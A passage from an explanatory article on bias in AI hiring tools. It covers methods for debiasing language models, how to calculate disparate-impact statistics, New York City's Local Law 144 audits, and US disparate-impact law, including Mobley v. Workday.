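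Transformed reward expectation matching did best on the open answers. One pair of prompts was about helping a "white grandma" or a "black grandma" find a Medicare plan. After ordinary GRPO, the advice for the Black grandmother included "culturally competent" support and searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The transformed method produced similar practical advice in both cases. Its pair of answers scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for the GRPO pair.

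Response matching did well on forced choices but poorly on open answers. A forced choice depends on a single prediction, which the method directly controls, but small differences can accumulate over a long answer. If a model had a 0.5% chance at each word of starting a remark about the user's race, a 400-word answer would contain at least one 87% of the time. In one example, a Black user and a White user asked about savings. The model's next-token probabilities were very close for the two users, but only the answer to the Black user recommended Black-led institutions and churches.

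Reward symmetrisation reduced stereotypes, but the model still added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary. When asked to explain two kinds of mortgage, it gave a man a neutral comparison but told a woman that fixed rates were safer because women were more likely to have lower incomes and career interruptions.

The methods slowed the decline in even-handedness, but none restored it to the level of the starting model. Going back to the starting model would not be a solution, because it was not very useful. A stronger version of the transformed method narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions further, but it lowered the general reward and the scores for open answers.

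Using only BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, could also have hidden the problem, because every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, looked less biased on it than the starting model.

In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues added prompts for which the group mattered, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, and applied the matching only to pairs that should receive the same answer. The quality of the answers that should differ stayed close to its starting level, whereas it fell under ordinary GRPO. But the final gap in yes-or-no decisions was the same with or without the matching, and the transformed method was less accurate on multiple-choice questions that required distinguishing between groups.

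These are good reasons to test for bias again after reinforcement learning. The transformed method looks promising for written advice, but the evidence comes from one small model. τ can't change names, so an employer would need a better rewriter before using the method on résumés.

### Making the reward itself fairer

Another approach is to change the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train it under a fairness constraint. For each group, they calculate the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. In the simplest version, these averages may differ between groups only by a set tolerance. Training minimises

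L + λC,

where L is the usual loss and C measures how far the model breaks the constraint. The program raises λ while the model is breaking the constraint, so the developer doesn't have to find the right value by hand.

They also tried an equalised odds version and one they call counterfactual fairness, which requires equal averages among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age or education. Despite its name, this last version is a conditional form of demographic parity and involves no swapped prompts. A reward model could satisfy any of these constraints on average and still score the same answer differently when the prompt names another group.

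The table shows the bias score on BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer. Lower is better.

| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | "Counterfactual fairness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on these questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi-3. But the baselines were the original language models, not reward models trained without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the reward training itself. Choi and colleagues prove that, apart from a small error, a model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary reward. The BBQ results don't test this, because the reward model chose the answers directly.

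Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, instead use a small reward model that scores how biased an answer is. They asked language models to pick the most and least biased sentences from sets of four, then trained the reward model on the results. They used GRPO with this reward model to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier bias training.

GRPO did better than two other common training methods, DPO and PPO. On unanswerable BBQ questions, Phi-2 correctly declined to choose a group 27.5% of the time before training and 31.2% after, still below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Having the model write eight answers to each prompt instead of four raised the figure to 37.8%. With Llama 3.2, all three methods made the BBQ results worse, though GRPO did best on the other tests.

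Because the scorer rates each answer separately, it can remove hostile or stereotyped language but can't detect whether two people received equally good advice. A polite, accurate answer to a man and a polite but less useful answer to a woman could both receive the top score. Demir and colleagues' objectives address this by comparing the two sets of answers.

### Choosing the facts before the model writes

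*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and controls the facts it writes about. For example, an analyst might want invented profiles of job applicants to test an employment service. If a language model fills in a woman's education, job and salary, it might repeat stereotypes or existing labour-market inequalities.

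Their system first estimates how these attributes are related in real population data. It then uses a causal diagram to remove the effects the analyst considers unfair. The analyst might remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep any effect that comes through education, as in Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific fairness. The system draws a complete set of attributes from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

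The researchers tested this with four language models on three sets of survey data and one synthetic population. When they removed every effect, with no exceptions, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. Results were similar across the four models, as expected when the system supplies the facts.

The method needs representative population data and a credible causal diagram. It is useful for generating fictional people, but not for deciding whether to interview a real applicant, whose education and career are already fixed. It also doesn't control how the model describes the person, so a story about a woman could give her a fair salary and still contain stereotypes.

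## Calculating disparate impact from outcomes

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the intent. The usual measure in American hiring is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. An employer has to count its actual decisions to calculate these rates, because swap tests don't show how often a résumé screener selects real applicants from each group.

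The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the Guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional, but their legal status does not affect the calculation.

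### Counting the decisions

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose one decision, such as whom to interview for a particular job, and the period to cover.
2. List everyone who applied, with each person's group.
3. Divide the number selected from each group by the number who applied.
4. Divide each group's selection rate by the highest one, which gives the impact ratios.
5. Test whether chance could explain the differences, then repeat the calculation for each job and each stage of hiring.

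The employer should choose the period and pool before looking at any results. Otherwise it could try several combinations and report the one with the best ratio.

The ratio can depend on who counts as an applicant. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines does not count people who withdraw. The screener in our example selected 35 of 100 applicants from group B and 200 of 400 from group A. Suppose that 30 of the 65 people it did not select from group B had given up halfway through a long online form. Group B's selection rate would then be 35 of 70, and the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 1.00. But the form itself might be causing the disparity, so the employer should count the people who drop out as a separate stage.

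The Guidelines start with the whole hiring process for a job and look at its stages only if the whole process has an adverse impact. Suppose the employer then hires 50 of the 200 people it interviews from group A and 12 of the 35 from group B. It has hired 12.5% of the original applicants from group A and 12% of those from group B, a ratio of 0.96, so federal agencies would usually not examine the screener. Yet if the screener had selected group B at group A's rate, 15 more people from group B would have had an interview.

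Small gaps can also build up, because the ratios between two groups multiply from stage to stage. Two stages with ratios of 0.85 give an overall ratio of 0.72. Shippen (2026), in *Adverse Impact Analysis in Applicant Flow*, points out that AI tools add new decision points, such as automatic qualification checks, video interview scores and rankings. An employer that wants to measure its text model's effect should therefore calculate the ratio for that stage alone.

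### Whether chance could explain the gap

The standard test for two selection rates is the z-test:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)].

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the screener, p is 235/500, or 47%, and z is 0.15/0.0558 = 2.69. If the groups had the same underlying selection rate, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

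The table compares the screener with a much smaller employer and a much larger one. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the underlying rates were equal.

| Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval | z | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.93 | 2.69 | 0.7% |
| 20 of 40 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.37 | 1.10 | 27% |
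| 10,000 of 20,000 | 9,600 of 20,000 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 4.00 | under 0.01% |

The screener fails the four-fifths rule, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap in selection rates. This is the clearest sign of disparate impact in the table, but the interval for the ratio extends to 0.93, so the long-run ratio could be 0.8 or higher. The gap also doesn't show why the screener selects fewer people from group B. In this example, we know that most of the gap comes from the groups' different shares of qualified applicants, but an employer rarely has labels reliable enough to establish that.

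The small employer has the same ratio, but it is weak evidence because it is based on so few people. Two different decisions would have made the selection rates equal, at 45% each. A z-test on 60 people would detect a real gap of this size only about one time in five, so a nonsignificant result doesn't clear the employer either. The EEOC gives this weakness as its reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule rather than significance tests. The Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period when the numbers are small. If the same figures came up four years running, z would reach 2.2.

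The large employer passes the four-fifths rule easily, but the gap between its selection rates is almost certainly not due to chance. It would have selected 400 more people from group B if it had selected them at group A's rate. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. No formula determines practical significance. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against applicants with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would treat that as adverse impact.

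The z-test relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. A common guideline is to use Fisher's exact test if any cell of the table, counting both those selected and those rejected, would be expected to contain fewer than five people under equal treatment. Fisher's test takes the total number of places as fixed, calculates the probability of every possible division of them between the groups, and adds up the probabilities of the divisions that are no more likely than the actual one. Suppose an employer selects 6 of 10 people from group A and 1 of 10 from group B. The z-test gives 2.34, and a difference at least this large would happen by chance 1.9% of the time. Fisher's test gives 5.7%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

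*Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* uses a similar model, with a fixed number of places, to calculate how often the rule gives the wrong answer. If the small employer drew its 27 names at random, one group or the other would have a ratio below 0.8 about 41% of the time. With the screener's 500 applicants, this would happen 7% to 8% of the time. The ratio measures only the size of the gap, so it should be read alongside the test, which indicates how far to trust it.

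### How pooling hides a disparity

Combining results from several jobs gives a larger sample but can hide what happens in each job, for example when an employer uses the same screening company for two jobs.

| | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | B's rate divided by A's | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.25 | −1.42 |
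| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

People from group B who applied for job 1 were much less likely to get an interview. The pooled figures look fine because other people from group B did better in job 2, but that does not help those who applied for job 1.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any single job, as happened in the Berkeley admissions data. Suppose the acceptance rate is 60% for both groups in one job and 20% for both in another. If 300 of group A's 400 applicants choose the first job but only 40 of group B's 100 do, the pooled rates are 50% for A and 36% for B, a ratio of 0.72.

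When each job has too few applicants to test alone, the Mantel–Haenszel test is a better way to combine the jobs. For each job, it takes the number selected from group B and subtracts the number we would expect if both groups had that job's overall selection rate, then adds up the differences. In the Berkeley-like example, the differences are all zero, so the false gap disappears. In the table above, they are −10 and +5, which partly cancel, and the result is not significant. The test can detect a disadvantage that recurs across many jobs, but an employer still has to look at each large job separately.

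### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this problem in records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Because the models did not read text, the results are limited evidence about résumé screeners, but the method for counting outcomes is the same.

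Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the positions, then tested each one with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
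| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule, as researchers from pymetrics had reported earlier. But 82 of 772 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants even after the correction, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants had been recommended for them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have succeeded.

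Even grouping similar jobs hid most of this. In computer and mathematical occupations, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but one position in six had an adverse impact after correction.

To limit false alarms across hundreds of tests, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the m results by their probability of arising by chance, from smallest to largest, and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. It then accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. With four jobs and probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The first two jobs pass, but the third does not, although it would have counted as significant if tested by itself. On average, no more than about 5% of the results the method accepts should be false alarms.

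The correction doesn't justify an employer ignoring the other positions. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can pick out the positions that look worst.

Pymetrics had tried to prevent this. It aimed to debias every model before release, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that it constrained the training of the seven models they inspected. The study doesn't establish why this wasn't enough. Perhaps the people who applied for a given job differed from those in the data used to check the model. Whatever the cause, a model that passes a fairness check during training still needs to be checked on the people who actually apply.

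The study covers only one vendor, and its data are several years old. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, and they couldn't see whom the employers hired.

Calculating a separate impact ratio for each position can still miss the harm to people who are rejected repeatedly, because the ratio counts decisions without tracking who received them. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent.

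### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires this kind of calculation for some hiring tools. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's rules apply when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

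For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the ordinary impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scores above it, and divides each share by the highest group's share. Both calculations must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. The law sets no pass mark, and the rules do not require a significance test on the ratios.

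They also allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, as in one of the city's worked examples. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating separate ratios for each position and warn that the city's guidance may conflict with this.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours tracking down published results. They found 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024, and just over half included at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race or race and sex combined. They could not tell which job the tool was for in 62% of the audits, and they often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

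The rules let an auditor use test data when there are too few real records, and about one report in six used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit like that doesn't test the tool, so it will find nearly equal ratios however biased the tool is.

### The choice of cut-off

The law's ratio for scored tools uses the median, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

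| Share of group A above the cut-off | Share of group B above the cut-off | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.3% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.53 |

If the groups were the same size, the ratio at the sample's median would be 0.82. An employer could publish that figure and then use the same model to interview only the top tenth, where the ratio is 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores. I would expect an audit to at least use the cut-off that the employer applies.

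Bommasani and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They used the cut-off of 0.5 that pymetrics recommended, but some clients split the recommended applicants into two levels, and others divided all applicants into five levels. A client that interviewed only the top fifth could have had quite different ratios.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and some employers don't ask. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those without.

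The missing people could change the ratio in either direction, but there are limits to how far. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x other applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

Suppose another 50 people applied to the screener without stating their group. Group B's selection rate could then be anywhere from 23% to 57%. If group A's rate stayed at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.47, or group B could have the higher rate.

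The range narrows if we know how many of the 50 unknown applicants the screener selected. If it selected 22, the worst case for group B is that all 22 belong to group A and the 28 rejected applicants all belong to group B, which gives a ratio of 0.52. In the best case, the groups are reversed and the ratio is 1.00. That range is still wide, given that only one applicant in eleven is unknown. The New York rules require auditors to report the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the number selected too, which would take little extra work.

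Gerchick and colleagues applied the wider limits to the published audits, and for 70% of the ratios the lower limit was below 0.8. This overstates the likely problem, because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

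An employer can also infer each person's race from their name and perhaps their address. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and used only what applicants had stated. Inference can supply race where applicants didn't state it, but mistakes tend to make the groups look more alike. Suppose a program labels 80% of each group in the screener's data correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to who was selected.

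| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A (320 from A, 20 from B) | 340 | 167 | 49.1% |
| Labelled B (80 from A, 80 from B) | 160 | 68 | 42.5% |

The ratio is now 0.87, so the screener appears to pass. Half of the people labelled B belong to group A, and their higher selection rate hides most of the gap. If the employer knows the true groups for a sample of applicants, it can estimate how often the program makes each mistake and use those error rates to recover the original selection rates.

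That correction fails if the mistakes are related to the decisions. For example, a screener might treat applicants with names that sound Black worse than Black applicants with other names. A program that infers race from names would label many of the second group as White, so the audit would measure how the screener treats names more than how it treats Black applicants. It is better to ask applicants their race, explain why, and keep their answers from whoever makes the decision.

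### Intersecting groups

The EEOC's guidance does not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and White men. The EEOC reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That may often be true, but it is not guaranteed. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 White men, 40 of 100 White women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women are selected at the same rate, and so are Black and White applicants, but the selection rate for Black men is 0.67 times the rate for White men.

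In the pymetrics data, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, because splitting the groups by sex creates more groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate, against which the others are compared. Black women's pooled selection rate was 53.0%, slightly above Black men's.

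New York requires the combined categories, but they can be very small. One of the city's examples has 168 applicants scored for "culture fit". Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so a single changed score would move that group's rate by 25 percentage points. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this group makes up 2.4%.

In the same example, White applicants have a ratio of 0.58, because 15 of 40 scored above the median, compared with 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants. Taken alone, this difference is significant (z = 2.18). But the auditor compares six racial or ethnic groups with the highest one, and after a correction for six tests, it is no longer significant. With so few applicants, it would be better to publish the counts and wait for more data than to draw conclusions from the ratios.

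### Enforcement in New York

An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Employers have had little reason to worry about these penalties. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action and had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

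The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The compliance site RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the city had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17.

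The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out Local Law 144 audits itself, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

The law may also need new definitions. It takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form larger companies use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in December that the agency had voted to drop the requirement. New York could keep the same categories by writing them into its own rules.

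## The legal standing of disparate impact and of debiasing

In the United States, a résumé screener's impact ratio is only evidence in a disparate-impact case. Whether the ratio is 0.70 or 0.96, a court must answer other questions before it decides if the screener is legal. Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact claims since 2025, but applicants can still sue.

### The three steps

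Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements violated Title VII even without such intent.

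A 1989 decision made such claims harder to win. Congress reversed part of it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
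3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step of a disparate impact case. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for turning this one part of the law into a "disparate impact" metric and building it into fairness software.

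Failing the rule doesn't settle a case. In our example, even a perfect screener would have an impact ratio of 0.67, because a smaller share of group B is qualified. The employer would still have an excellent defence at the second step, provided that the "qualified" labels measured the ability to do the job.

Passing the rule doesn't settle a case either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White candidates, so the process favoured Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was not a defence against a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test. The employer with an overall hiring ratio of 0.96 but a screener ratio of 0.70 could face the same kind of claim.

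### Debiasing as a source of alternatives

Debiasing methods matter most at the third step. Suppose an applicant from group B sues, and the employer shows that its screener predicts job performance. The applicant's expert then retrains the model with one of these methods and gets the result in the second column.

| | Existing screener | Retrained screener |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, group A | 200 of 400 | 193 of 400 |
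| Selected, group B | 35 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Qualified people among the 235 selected | 210 | 210 |
| Selection rate among the qualified, group A | 75% | 72.5% |
| Selection rate among the qualified, group B | 75% | 90% |

The retrained screener finds as many qualified people with the same number of interviews, so an employer that refused to adopt it would be in a weak legal position. But the retrained screener no longer satisfies equal opportunity. The third step requires a smaller disparity in selection, and when base rates differ, reducing that disparity can mean treating qualified people from the two groups less equally.

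Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that less discriminatory alternatives to a model usually exist, because many models can predict about equally well while selecting different people. They want the companies that build and use these models to have a duty to search for such alternatives. The *fairlib* experiments give some support to the claim that alternatives exist, since balancing the groups in the training data made the biography classifier fairer and more accurate.

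However, an alternative that looks better on one dataset may not be better for real applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) makes this point and argues that a purely numerical definition is inadequate without data held out for testing. The pymetrics records illustrate the risk of relying on one dataset. A very accurate screener may also have no equally effective alternative, given Zhao and Gordon's limit on accuracy under equal selection rates.

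### The federal government's case against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In support, the Office of Legal Counsel argued in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability for unequal numbers will start making decisions by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office concluded that it also forbids the government to pressure employers into doing so.

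The opinion would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way, and it narrows each of the three steps:

- Applicants must prove that the particular practice, and not some outside cause, produced the disparity.
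- Employers need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related.
- An alternative must work just as well, taking account of cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

Under the last condition, an adversary that lowered accuracy by a point or two would probably not count as an alternative. Even one that matched the original model's accuracy might not count if it took many training runs to tune. Simple resampling would be more likely to qualify.

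The opinion is right that the Supreme Court has worried about this problem. In a 2015 housing case, the Court said that liability based solely on a statistical disparity might raise serious constitutional questions. But the three-step test doesn't impose liability for a disparity alone, because the employer always has a chance to justify the practice.

The second limit is the hardest to reconcile with the law. A high-school requirement and a general intelligence test are exactly what Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. According to the opinion, there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race. Yet the Supreme Court accepted the finding of no intent and still ruled against the company. In 1991 Congress also required employers to prove job-relatedness, and a presumption in their favour removes much of that burden.

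Lawyers have told employers not to assume that the doctrine is dead. Crowell & Moring notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the opinion is "not an obituary". It also reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, criticised the agency for retreating from disparate impact as employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

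### What has changed and what remains

Several agencies have acted on the new policy. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 31 July, OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the government's own personnel regulations. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

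The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. In October, the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

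Rescinding the Guidelines would remove a familiar standard but would not repeal the 1991 Act. The EEOC acknowledges that its power to issue binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its reading of the statute does not bind the courts. The government has also approved the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). These requirements are separate from the workforce report that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December to abolish (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). An employer that stopped collecting applicants' race and sex because of that vote would be making a mistake and would lose the data it needs to calculate its impact ratios.

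Some states are moving the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute.

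### Mobley v. Workday

With federal agencies stepping back, private lawsuits matter more. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discrimination against its customers' applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used Workday. Some rejections came within hours, and the plaintiffs argue that the Morehouse College listing on his résumé could have indicated his race (BIN, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Karvonen and Marks used the same college as a racial cue in their tests.

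Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She allowed disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. The EEOC had supported Mobley at an earlier stage (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action. People aged 40 or over can choose to join, and more than 15,000 have done so.

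The court made four important rulings in 2026:

- **6 March:** Job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the opposite.
- **29 May:** Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were privileged.
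- **22 June:** Claims under California law can go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. So can a claim that the tools used signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. The judge dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, according to Maatman and colleagues.
- **July:** Workday cannot appeal immediately against the March ruling, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

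The May ruling could have the widest effect on debiasing. It lets a company look for problems without giving its opponents the results, which may encourage more testing. But it makes the third step harder for applicants, who can't easily show that a fairer model would work as well without seeing how the existing one performs. The court also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it.

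In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three different features, built by two companies and configured by each customer, and that there is no evidence the features ever scored most of the people who joined the collective.

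Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat a rejection as evidence that the software caused it. But people who sue over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. To find out whether the features made a difference, someone would have to compare the groups' selection rates at the screening stage. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case did not include it.

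Judge Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly leaves age claims aside, because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. A court could therefore accept the opinion's reasoning and still let the collective action over age claims continue.

### Whether debiasing is itself discrimination

Most debiasing methods use the protected attribute at some point. An employer that adjusts its model to avoid a disparate-impact claim could therefore face a disparate-treatment claim from people in the other group.

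The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, found that White candidates had done better, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit. But the Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. Debiasing a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than like what New Haven did, which more closely resembles replacing a model after seeing who it selected.

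It also matters whether the system needs to know each applicant's group.

| Method | Uses group labels in development | Uses the applicant's group in each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training on swapped names | No | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No |
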